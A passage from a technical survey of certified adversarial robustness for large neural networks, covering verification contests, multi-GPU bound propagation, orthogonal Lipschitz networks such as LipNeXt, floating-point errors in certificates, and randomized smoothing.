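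The slow queries are probably those that change the most pixels. Changing one pixel affects only 576 of the 3.2 million neurons in the first layer and 1,600 of those in the second. The rest keep fixed values, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate them. The affected area grows in later layers, but these have far fewer neurons. A proof about a single pixel therefore covers only a small part of the network's possible behaviour, despite the 138 million parameters, while the three slow proofs probably cover much more.

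#### ResNets for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet

The ResNets, whose shortcuts carry values past groups of layers, are a better test of ordinary image robustness, although they have only about a fortieth of VGG-16's parameters. They have 17 or 19 convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Their designers used CROWN during training, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary classifiers. CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The TinyImageNet network probably takes cropped images, since its 9,408 listed inputs equal 56 × 56 × 3.

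With 100 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 queries for CIFAR-100 and 177 of 200 for TinyImageNet. It proved robustness in 63.5% and 69.5% of the queries, respectively. These rates are not certified accuracies, because the designers removed the images that plain CROWN could certify and kept some with known adversarial examples. The results show that the newer methods can prove many queries on which CROWN alone fails.

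SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much the extra methods matter. It runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits cases. It proved none of the ResNet queries, and across the main track it proved 544 queries while the winner proved 1,982. Some of the difference may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU. On malware-detection networks with up to 1.5 million parameters, it proved 120 queries and the winner proved 121, so these networks are easy to verify with linear bounds even without splitting.

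#### How the rules hold sizes down

Linear bound propagation can verify larger networks than those in the contest, whose rules and hardware favour small ones. Teams could choose a GPU with 24 GB of memory, an older one with 16 GB, or a machine without a GPU. The weights alone of a network with six billion parameters, at four bytes each, would fill the 24 GB GPU.

The time limits for all the queries in a benchmark may total at most six hours. The *VNN-COMP 2021 Report* (2021) gives the same limit, so it has not changed as verifiers have improved. For VGG-16, the limit allows an average of 20 minutes per query, and the slowest proof took more than 18 minutes. The organisers did not enforce the limit strictly, and two benchmarks in the main track had budgets of 11.5 and 15 hours.

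Benchmark designers also shrink their networks to suit the verifiers. The CIFAR-100 benchmark has kept only two of its four networks from 2022. In the object-detection benchmark, a much smaller network replaces the main part of YOLOv2, a well-known detector. A contest with larger machines and longer time limits would probably include larger networks, but the results cannot show how much larger.

### A logistics network with 106 million parameters

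Outside the contest, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report in *Veriphi* that they verified a network almost the same size as VGG-16. It has 105,847,690 parameters and 23,840 inputs, and assigns transport frames for aircraft parts to flights and racks. They tested ten problems at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, using attacks followed by CROWN-type bounds. They verified four as robust and found counterexamples for the other six, taking an average of 2.6 seconds per problem.

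These results are weak evidence for verification at that size. The reported peak memory is 380 MB, but the weights alone would need 423 MB at the usual four bytes each. Lower numerical precision could explain the memory figure, but the paper does not mention using it. The listed layer sizes also seem to give only about 32 million weights, unless the network has layers the paper does not describe.

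The paper's experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, have a more serious problem. For one network trained with intervals, the share of verified images rises from 18% at a radius of 0.01 to 78% at 0.08. A proof for the larger radius also covers the smaller one, so the share should fall or stay the same as the radius grows. Each figure comes from a random sample of 512 images, and chance cannot explain a difference of 60 points. Either the measurements or their labels in the paper are wrong. The logistics results come from the same software.

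The paper also claims that the logistics network keeps satisfying its constraints, such as weight limits, when the problem changes slightly. But the check it describes only tests whether the chosen class stays the same, which would not prove that the choice satisfies the constraints either before or after the change.

### Splitting a network across GPUs

If memory is the limit, one remedy is to use more GPUs. Developers of large language models already split their networks across many GPUs during training, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for doing this to the software behind α,β-CROWN. All their experiments used two GPUs with 48 GB of memory each.

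Tensor parallelism splits the weights and the backward pass's coefficients across GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested its memory use on a network with 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and a single output, which makes about 1.07 billion weights. They ran CROWN on a batch of 2,048 examples at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01. Peak memory was 26.8 GB with one GPU and 13.5 GB per GPU with two.

This network is unusually easy to bound for its size because it has only one hidden layer. Intervals already give the exact range of every neuron, and CROWN needs only one backward pass per input. The weights take up about 4.3 GB. The large batch probably accounts for much of the remaining memory, since storing one number per hidden neuron for each of the 2,048 inputs already takes 2.1 GB. The experiment shows that the software can compute bounds for a network with a billion weights, but not that the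 bounds are tight enough to certify anything, and no accuracy is reported.

Tensor parallelism works much worse on deeper networks. Computing exact CROWN ranges for the neurons inside a divided block would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals there instead. They compared the results with ordinary CROWN on digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, at a radius of 0.02. The bounds agreed to within rounding error with two layers, but differed by about 2.5 on one four-layer network, by 4.0 to 5.6 on another, and by 750 to 792 with six layers. The six-layer bounds were still valid, but they would almost never prove anything, because the error is far larger than the usual margin between two classes. The six-layer network has fewer than a million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the one-layer network.

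Fully sharded data parallelism avoids this loss. Each GPU stores part of every weight matrix, and the GPUs assemble each full matrix just before using it and discard it afterwards. The arithmetic does not change, and the bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those computed on one GPU. On fully connected networks with at least 4,096 neurons per layer, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%. Every GPU still holds all the coefficients, which limited the savings and means that each additional GPU would save less memory than the one before.

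For branch and bound, dividing the weights saved almost no memory, because the α values take up most of it. The table compares the weights with the peak memory for each GPU.

| Network | Method | Weights | Peak memory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 1.07 billion weights | CROWN, 2,048 inputs | 4.3 GB | 26.8 GB | 6 |
| Larger CIFAR-100 ResNet | α-CROWN | 95 MB | 4.6 GB | 49 |
| Six-layer digit classifier | Branch and bound, 4,096 cases | 1.5 MB | 1.5 GB | about 1,000 |
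| Small vision transformer | Branch and bound | 0.3 MB | 1.0 GB | about 3,400 |

For the ResNet, α-CROWN proved the property before any splitting. Its peak memory was slightly higher on two GPUs than on one, because exchanging the weights used more memory than dividing them saved. The size of this network is uncertain, since 95 MB of weights would hold about 24 million parameters, but Ladner and colleagues list at most 3.8 million for the CIFAR-100 networks. Even at 95 MB, the weights are only about 2% of peak memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the α values among GPUs.

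Parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty for this method, partly because networks and layers with many parameters often have relatively few neurons. The one-layer network has almost eight times as many parameters as VGG-16, but VGG-16 has 52 times as many ReLU neurons (about 13.6 million). Within VGG-16, a single fully connected layer has 74% of the parameters but only 4,096 neurons. The first two convolutional layers have 47% of the neurons and 0.03% of the parameters.

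## How did Lipschitz networks reach two billion parameters?

Researchers reached this size by giving every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1 and finding a way to keep it there during training that takes little computation. LipNeXt, the two-billion-parameter image classifier from the first section, certifies 41.2% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), and a version trained for a radius of 1 certifies 22.4%. Size explains only part of this result, since BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million parameters, certifies 40.7% at the smaller radius when its training includes computer-generated images.

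### From a margin to a radius

Suppose the network's list of class scores has Lipschitz constant L in ℓ2 distance. If the input moves by a distance d, the list moves by at most Ld. The most efficient way to close the margin between two classes is to lower one score by t and raise the other by t. This closes the margin by 2t and moves the list by √(t² + t²) = √2·t. A movement of Ld can therefore close a margin of at most √2·Ld, so the answer cannot change within

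radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L).

With two classes, a network can use a single score whose sign gives the predicted class. The radius is then the absolute value of the score divided by the score's Lipschitz constant, without the √2.

If L is 1, a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2 and a radius of 1 requires a margin of 1.41. Multiplying every score by ten would not increase the certified radius, because it would also multiply L by ten. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to show that a common method of correcting a network's confidence leaves every certified radius unchanged.

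Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so certifiers usually bound it by multiplying the layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. The product is often far too high, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 100.

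The error grows quickly with depth when the layers are random. In a chain of ten wide linear layers with random weights, scaled so that a typical vector keeps its length, each layer has a constant of about 2. The product of these constants is about 1,000, but the constant of the whole chain is about 5.3. With twenty layers, the product is about a million and the true constant is about 7.5.

In ordinary trained networks, the true Lipschitz constant is also large. *Lipschitz Thinking* gives the example of ResNet-56, an ordinary classifier, which has a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image. That margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 146, and even knowing the constant exactly would not allow a certified radius above 0.07. On the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a margin of only about 0.34 but a certified radius of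 0.24.

Orthogonal layers solve both problems. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. Such a matrix only rotates or reflects, so it preserves every distance. No direction is stretched more than another, and the product of the constants is exactly 1 for any number of layers. The pair of sums from the earlier sections is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, so the product of the constants for ten layers is 32. This is the true figure, whereas interval bounds gave 1,024.

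The activation function also affects how tight the bound is. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it discards negative numbers, which shrinks many distances and makes the bound loose again. Many Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts pairs of neurons and keeps both values.

In principle, a Lipschitz constant of 1 need not reduce accuracy. With two classes, the distance from an input to the decision boundary, counted as negative on one side, is a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. A network that computed this distance would certify the true radius for every input. In practice, the main difficulty has been training networks to find a function with large margins.

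### Earlier ways to constrain the layers

An ordinary training step doesn't keep the weight matrices orthogonal. Most methods before LipNeXt therefore train unconstrained numbers and convert them into a constrained layer each time the network runs. The methods differ in how they do this conversion and how much computation it takes.

- **Cayley** layers start from a skew-symmetric matrix A, which changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped, and compute (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which is always orthogonal. A convolution needs one such inversion for every spatial frequency, so the layer also has to transform the image into frequencies and back.
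- **SOC** uses the matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which is also orthogonal. Each term is another convolution of the input, so the extra cost remains after training. Cutting the series short can also push the constant above 1.
- **AOL**, which Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, introduced, only rescales the weights so that the constant is at most 1. This is cheap, and training brings the weights close to orthogonal anyway.
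- **SLL**, from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), applies a similar rescaling inside a residual layer, which subtracts a correction from its input instead of replacing it.
- **LiResNet**, from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), does not fix the constants in advance. It estimates them during training by power iteration, which multiplies a vector by the weights again and again, and adds a penalty when their product is large.
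- **BRONet** builds each orthogonal matrix as a reflection, I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. V has fewer columns than rows, so the matrix to invert is small, but the convolutions still need frequencies and complex numbers.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 without generated images, in per cent. The figures come from Hu and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
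|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC-20 | 27 million | 76.3 | 62.6 | 36.0 |
| AOL Large | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| SLL X-Large | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |

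The type of layer explains little of the progress in the table. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced BRONet, compared seven types of layer in the same overall design, trained with the same generated images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, and the old Cayley layer reached 77.7%. The layers differed more in memory use, which limited the network to two main layers with LOT, the weakest type, six with Cayley and twelve with BRONet's type.

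On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues started from LiResNet and made three changes. A new loss function raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%, a different way of shrinking the image raised it to 37.1%, and the reflection layer raised it to 37.6%. The loss function gives less weight to images whose margins are already large. Its designers argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot have large margins everywhere, so training should focus on images whose margins are still small.

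### How LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal

LipNeXt needs no conversion step. Hu and colleagues store the orthogonal matrices themselves and update them in a way that keeps them orthogonal. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices, and an ordinary training step follows a straight line off this surface. LipNeXt moves along the surface instead:

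1. It computes the ordinary gradient and removes the part that points off the surface.
2. It turns the rest into a small skew-symmetric matrix A.
3. It replaces the current matrix X with X·exp(A), where exp(A) is the matrix exponential.

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is a rotation. In two dimensions, for example, exponentiating a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and θ and −θ off it gives a rotation by the angle θ. Multiplying an orthogonal matrix by a rotation gives another orthogonal matrix.

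An exact matrix exponential is slow to compute, but large networks train with small steps, so A is small and the first few terms of the series are enough. LipNeXt measures A by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It stops after the A² term if the norm is below 0.05, after A³ if it is below 0.25 and after A⁴ if it is below 1, and otherwise computes the full exponential. The truncated series adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update. SOC cannot use this shortcut because its A represents the whole layer, not a small change to it.

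Stopping after A² leaves a small error. For a rotation by θ, it stretches lengths by a factor of about 1 + θ⁴/8. At the 0.05 limit, the stretch is at most two parts in ten million per step. If the errors all pointed the same way, they could add up to 0.02% after 1,000 steps. A 32-layer LipNeXt applies the equivalent of 96 orthogonal matrices in a row, so its Lipschitz constant could then be 1.02 instead of 1.

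To remove these errors, LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch (one pass through the training data). It computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and sets all the singular values in Σ to 1, which leaves UVᵀ. The decomposition takes a lot of computation, but running it once per epoch is practical.

Training also uses Lookahead, which regularly moves the weights halfway back towards an earlier position. The average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal, so LipNeXt sums the small updates since that position and applies half the total. Without the re-projection, the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 falls from 73.2% to 72.3%, and without Lookahead it falls to 72.4%.

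### Shifts instead of convolutions

LipNeXt holds a list of numbers, called channels, for each position in the image. Its orthogonal matrices mix the channels within each position, but the network also has to combine information from neighbouring positions. Convolutions normally do this, but LipNeXt instead shifts one-sixteenth of the channels one position to the left, and the same share right, up and down. The other three-quarters stay in place. Values that leave one edge of the image re-enter at the opposite edge. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves distances exactly and needs no parameters.

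Hu and colleagues also argue that shifts are the only option of this kind. Their theorem covers convolutions that filter each channel separately and wrap around at the edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, possibly with the sign flipped.

The reason is easiest to see for a filter that covers part of one row. To preserve distances, the filter must have a dot product of zero with every shifted copy of itself. If it had two or more non-zero weights, it could be shifted until only the first and last of them overlapped, and the dot product would not be zero. This argument works when the filter is less than about half as wide as the image, which is the usual case. The published theorem omits this condition and fails on very small images. For example, on a row of three pixels, a filter with weights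 −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 also preserves distances. The exception does not affect LipNeXt's certificates, because shifts preserve distances on images of any size.

One LipNeXt block computes

output = β-Abs(M·Rᵀ·S(R(X + p)) + b).

Here X is the block's input and p is a learned number for each position, which helps the network tell positions apart. R is an orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels, S is the shift, and Rᵀ undoes the mixing, so each block shifts a different combination of channels. M is another orthogonal matrix, and b holds the biases. The activation function β-Abs takes the absolute value of a share β of the channels, normally three-quarters, and leaves the others unchanged. Unlike ReLU, it keeps the absolute value of every number. With β at one-half, it can do everything MaxMin does, because max(a, b) = (a + b + |a − b|)/2.

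The design works best when only some channels are shifted. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 73.2% to 53.6% with no shifts and to 67.4% when every channel is shifted. The choice of β matters much less, with accuracy staying between 72.5% and 73.2% for values from 0.5 to 1. The design leaves out attention, which in its usual form has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Nearly all the parameters are in R and M. In a network with 32 blocks and 5,792 channels, they have 32 × 2 × 5,792² entries, or about 2.1 billion. Doubling the number of channels (the network's width) quadruples the number of parameters.

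### Results on ImageNet

The table uses the comparison by Hu and colleagues. Each pair gives accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy, both in per cent. LipNeXt's results for the two radii come from separately trained networks.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Minutes per epoch | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 5.3 | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
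| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | – | 49.0 / 38.3 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 10.5 | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | – | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 8.9 | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 17.8 | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

The times are for one machine with eight H100 processors. The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt has about 12 times as many parameters as BRONet but takes less time per epoch, partly because it trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that GPUs process quickly. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in this format and had to use 32-bit numbers, and BRONet's complex arithmetic needs about as much memory and computation as 64-bit numbers. Doubling LipNeXt from one billion to two billion parameters also doubles its training time.

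Lipschitz networks can also certify large images, because a certificate requires only one prediction. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) certified street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in less than 0.1 seconds each, about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing. Their networks label every pixel, for instance as road or pedestrian, and the certificate limits how many labels an attack can change. An attack can change a set of labels only if the squares of those pixels' certified radii add up to no more than the square of the attack's ℓ2 size. If every pixel had a radius of 0.1, an attack of size 0.5 could change at most 25 of the million labels.

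### How much does size help?

The best evidence that size helps comes from LipNeXt networks that differ only in width or depth. Hu and colleagues trained them on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and certified them at a radius of 1. Using fewer classes makes the task easier, so these results can't be compared with those above. Each pair of numbers again gives accuracy and certified accuracy.

| Parameters | 32 layers, varying width | Width 2,048, varying depth |
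|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 40.5 / 22.9 (width 1,024) | 30.7 / 22.4 (8 layers) |
| 128 million | 43.5 / 24.5 (width 1,456) | 43.5 / 24.7 (16 layers) |
| 256 million | 45.8 / 26.2 (width 2,048) | 45.8 / 26.2 (32 layers) |
| 512 million | 48.5 / 28.2 (width 2,896) | 47.0 / 26.9 (64 layers) |
| 1 billion | 51.7 / 30.0 (width 4,096) | 47.5 / 26.8 (128 layers) |

As width grows from 1,024 to 4,096, the number of parameters doubles four times and certified accuracy rises by 7.1 points, or about 1.8 per doubling. The four gains are 1.6, 1.7, 2.0 and 1.8 points, with no sign of a slowdown in this range. Extra depth stops helping after 64 layers. With one billion parameters, 32 layers did best, but all five designs from 8 to 128 layers were within 1.4 points of one another.

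On the full ImageNet, the only available comparison shows a smaller effect. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters adds 1.3 points at a radius of 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255.

Other results show that size alone is not enough. An SLL network had already reached 1.1 billion parameters in 2023, before LipNeXt. On TinyImageNet, it certified 23.2% of images at 36/255, while a network with Sandwich layers and only 39 million parameters certified 24.7%. The smaller network was also more accurate on unaltered images and had higher certified accuracy at 72/255 and 108/255. LipNeXt's better design allowed it to certify 32.0% at 36/255 with 64 million parameters, about one-seventeenth as many as the SLL network.

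More training data can also substitute for size. Two million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet at 36/255 from 37.6% to 40.7%, slightly above the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and half a point below the two-billion version. LipNeXt did not use generated images on ImageNet, so the comparison favours BRONet, and it is unknown how much such images would help a network of LipNeXt's size. LipNeXt is still more accurate on unaltered images, at 57.0% against BRONet's 52.3%.

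On CIFAR-10, larger networks need more data to benefit fully from their size. Increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its certified accuracy by 2.0 points at a radius of 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small data set. With generated images, increasing the network from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy at all three radii, from 79.2% to 81.7% at the smallest and from 54.9% to 55.8% at the largest.

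*1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) reports that Lipschitz networks generally have more trouble fitting their training images than generalising to new ones. Larger networks can fit more, so size should plausibly help when data is plentiful. But data also has diminishing returns. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which each gain of about five points in certified accuracy required doubling the training set.

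### Rounding errors

The formula for the radius, like many verification algorithms, assumes exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a network running on rounded numbers has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close their inputs are. Errors can also arise when the certifier calculates L.

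In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found serious errors of this second kind in the certifier for GloRo, a training method whose loss function LiResNet later extended. They trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. This leaves the network's answers and its Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged, but the certifier computed a constant that was far too small. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but an attack then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

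A programming bug caused this failure. Rounding caused a similar one, in which the computed Lipschitz constant of a network with tiny weights was zero. Power iteration is unsafe even without bugs, because it approaches the largest singular value from below. Stopping early therefore gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code. The replacement calculates with exact fractions and uses Gram iteration, which approaches the singular value from above. The proof covers the certifier's calculations but assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic.

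Murray searched for false certificates from this verified program. For ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic, the search found some at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii, it found none for real test images. But someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. The program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, and at least 24 of these certificates were false. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 classifier produced at least 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

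Murray subtracts a worst-case rounding error from the margin before certifying. This lowers the unmodified digit classifier's certified accuracy only from 95.40% to 95.17%. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, at a radius of 0.141, certified accuracy falls from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% with measurements from a more precise run. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the theory behind the method but not the Python code that implements it.

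LipNeXt is more vulnerable to rounding error than these small classifiers because bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits. *Lipschitz Thinking* warns that the validity of LipNeXt's constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. By a rough calculation, rounding the entries of a large orthogonal matrix to bfloat16 would raise its constant from 1 to about 1.002, and the product for 96 such matrices would be about 1.2. If the certified network's weights were rounded this way, its claimed radii could be up to a fifth too large. The paper reports the format used for training but not for certification, so this error is possible but unconfirmed.

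Murray's method could not certify LipNeXt in bfloat16. It rejects any layer whose width times the largest relative rounding error is 1 or more, and at a width of 5,792 this product is about 23. In 32-bit arithmetic, Murray's formulas allow for an error of about 2% of the signal in each matrix multiplication. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has an ℓ2 length of roughly 200, so the allowance for a single multiplication is about 4, far more than the margin of 0.2 needed at a radius of 36/255.

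In 64-bit arithmetic, the same formulas give an error of about four parts in 100 billion per multiplication, which is negligible even after 96 multiplications. A rigorous certificate for LipNeXt therefore looks possible if Gram iteration bounds the constants of the final matrices and the network runs in 64-bit arithmetic. It would not cover a faster, lower-precision version of the network. The method would also need to be extended to LipNeXt's pooling and other steps, since Murray tested it only on fully connected ReLU networks with at most 3,072 inputs.

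## How far does randomized smoothing scale?

Randomized smoothing can certify a model of any size, as long as it can be run thousands of times per input, because the proof uses only the model's predictions. Published ImageNet results come from much smaller models than this would allow. One of the largest, from *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022), joins two existing networks with 857 million parameters in total and certifies 71.1% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. LipNeXt has more than twice as many parameters but certifies 41.2% at a radius less than a third as large. However, LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic, and each takes one prediction instead of about 10,000.

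### The theorem

Smoothing starts with a base classifier f and a noise level σ. It adds random noise to every input value, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g answers with the class that f is most likely to give for such a noisy copy. If f gives this class with probability p, and p is above one-half, the theorem of Cohen and colleagues states that

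g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1 for p = 0.841 and 2 for p = 0.977. A radius of 0.5 therefore requires f to give the same answer on 97.7% of noisy copies at σ = 0.25, on 84.1% at σ = 0.5 and on 69.1% at σ = 1.

The proof asks how much an attacker could gain by moving x a distance r:

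1. Let S be the set of all inputs that f assigns to class A. A noisy copy of x lands in S with probability p.
2. Moving x also moves the cloud of noisy copies. Of all sets that contain a share p of the original cloud, one loses the most when the cloud moves. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, this worst set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary lies at a right angle to the move, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
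3. After the move, x is r closer to this boundary, and a noisy copy lands in the worst set with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. This stays above one-half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

S can have any shape, so the proof needs no information about weights, layers or activation functions. The base classifier can even give random answers. No larger radius can be proved from p, because a classifier with a flat boundary has the same p and changes its answer just beyond the radius.

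The toy network from the first section has a flat boundary near the input (0.5, 0.3), at a distance of 0.25. With σ = 0.1, the boundary is 2.5 standard deviations away, so about 99.4% of noisy copies get class A. The theorem gives a radius of 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25, which equals the actual distance to the boundary.

Smoothing is closely related to the Lipschitz methods of the previous section. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of the probability of class A under the noise is a function of x with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The certified radius is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz bound, but this bound depends only on the noise level σ, not on the size of the network.

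### From noisy copies to a certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. **Selection.** Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and note the most common class.
2. **Estimation.** Run it on many new copies, usually 10,000 or 100,000, and count how often this class appears.
3. **Lower bound.** Compute a value that is below the true p with probability at least 1 − α, where α is usually 0.001.
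4. **Certificate or abstention.** If the lower bound is above one-half, return the class and the radius that the theorem gives for this bound. Otherwise, abstain.

The two sets of copies must be separate because a class that wins a count partly by luck has an inflated share in that count. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 estimation copies agree at σ = 0.5. The observed share of 0.99 would give a radius of 1.16, but the lower bound on the true share is about 0.9865, so the certified radius is 1.11.

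Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes much less computation. For a smoothed ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 26 million parameters, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies, but 0.15 seconds to predict its class with 100. The program abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can still force abstentions by pushing p to barely above one-half, where a program with a limited number of copies usually cannot determine which class is ahead.

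### The limit set by sampling

Even if every copy agrees, a finite sample cannot show that p equals 1. When all n copies give the same class, the lower bound is α^(1/n), so the largest possible radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With α = 0.001, this gives:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
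| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the certified radius than the one before, and reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 copies. Most images are far from the limit set by the number of copies anyway. If 95% of copies agree, the certified radius is about 1.44σ with 1,000 copies and 1.62σ with 100,000, and no number of copies could raise it above 1.645σ. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports that going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies on ImageNet raised its network's certified accuracy by at most one percentage point at any radius tested.

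Large radii therefore require more noise. Carlini and colleagues' results on ImageNet, with 10,000 copies per image, show how this affects certified accuracy. The last six columns give that accuracy in per cent. At radius 0, it is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly without abstaining.

| σ | Largest possible radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
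| 0.25 | 0.80 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 3.20 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

Every zero in the table is due to the sampling limit. Papers usually report the best noise level for each radius, so the published figures in a row often come from several classifiers.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) aims to combine the advantages of low and high noise by choosing σ separately for each image. The paper proves that this is valid as long as the choice stays the same throughout the certified ball. A second smoothed network chooses σ and certifies that the choice is stable, and the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned system certified 60.6% at a radius of 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0, beating an earlier adaptive method at the two smaller radii. It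 works over a wide range of radii, but in the same table, an ordinary smoothed classifier with a well-chosen fixed σ did better at each of the three. With σ fixed at 0.5, the ordinary classifier certified 64.4% at a radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0, and with σ fixed at 1.0, it certified 24.0% at 2.0. On CIFAR-10, the dual system beat every fixed noise level at a radius of 2.0, with 6.7% against 4.9% for the best of them, though its classifier had extra training on denoised images that the fixed-noise classifiers lacked.

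### Putting a denoiser before the classifier

The theorem applies to any base classifier, but the certificates are useful only if that classifier correctly classifies very noisy images. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and σ = 0.25, the noise has an ℓ2 length of about 97, nearly 200 times a radius of 0.5. An ordinary network is not trained on such images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their ResNet-50 on noisy photographs, and a very large model would need the same compute-intensive training.

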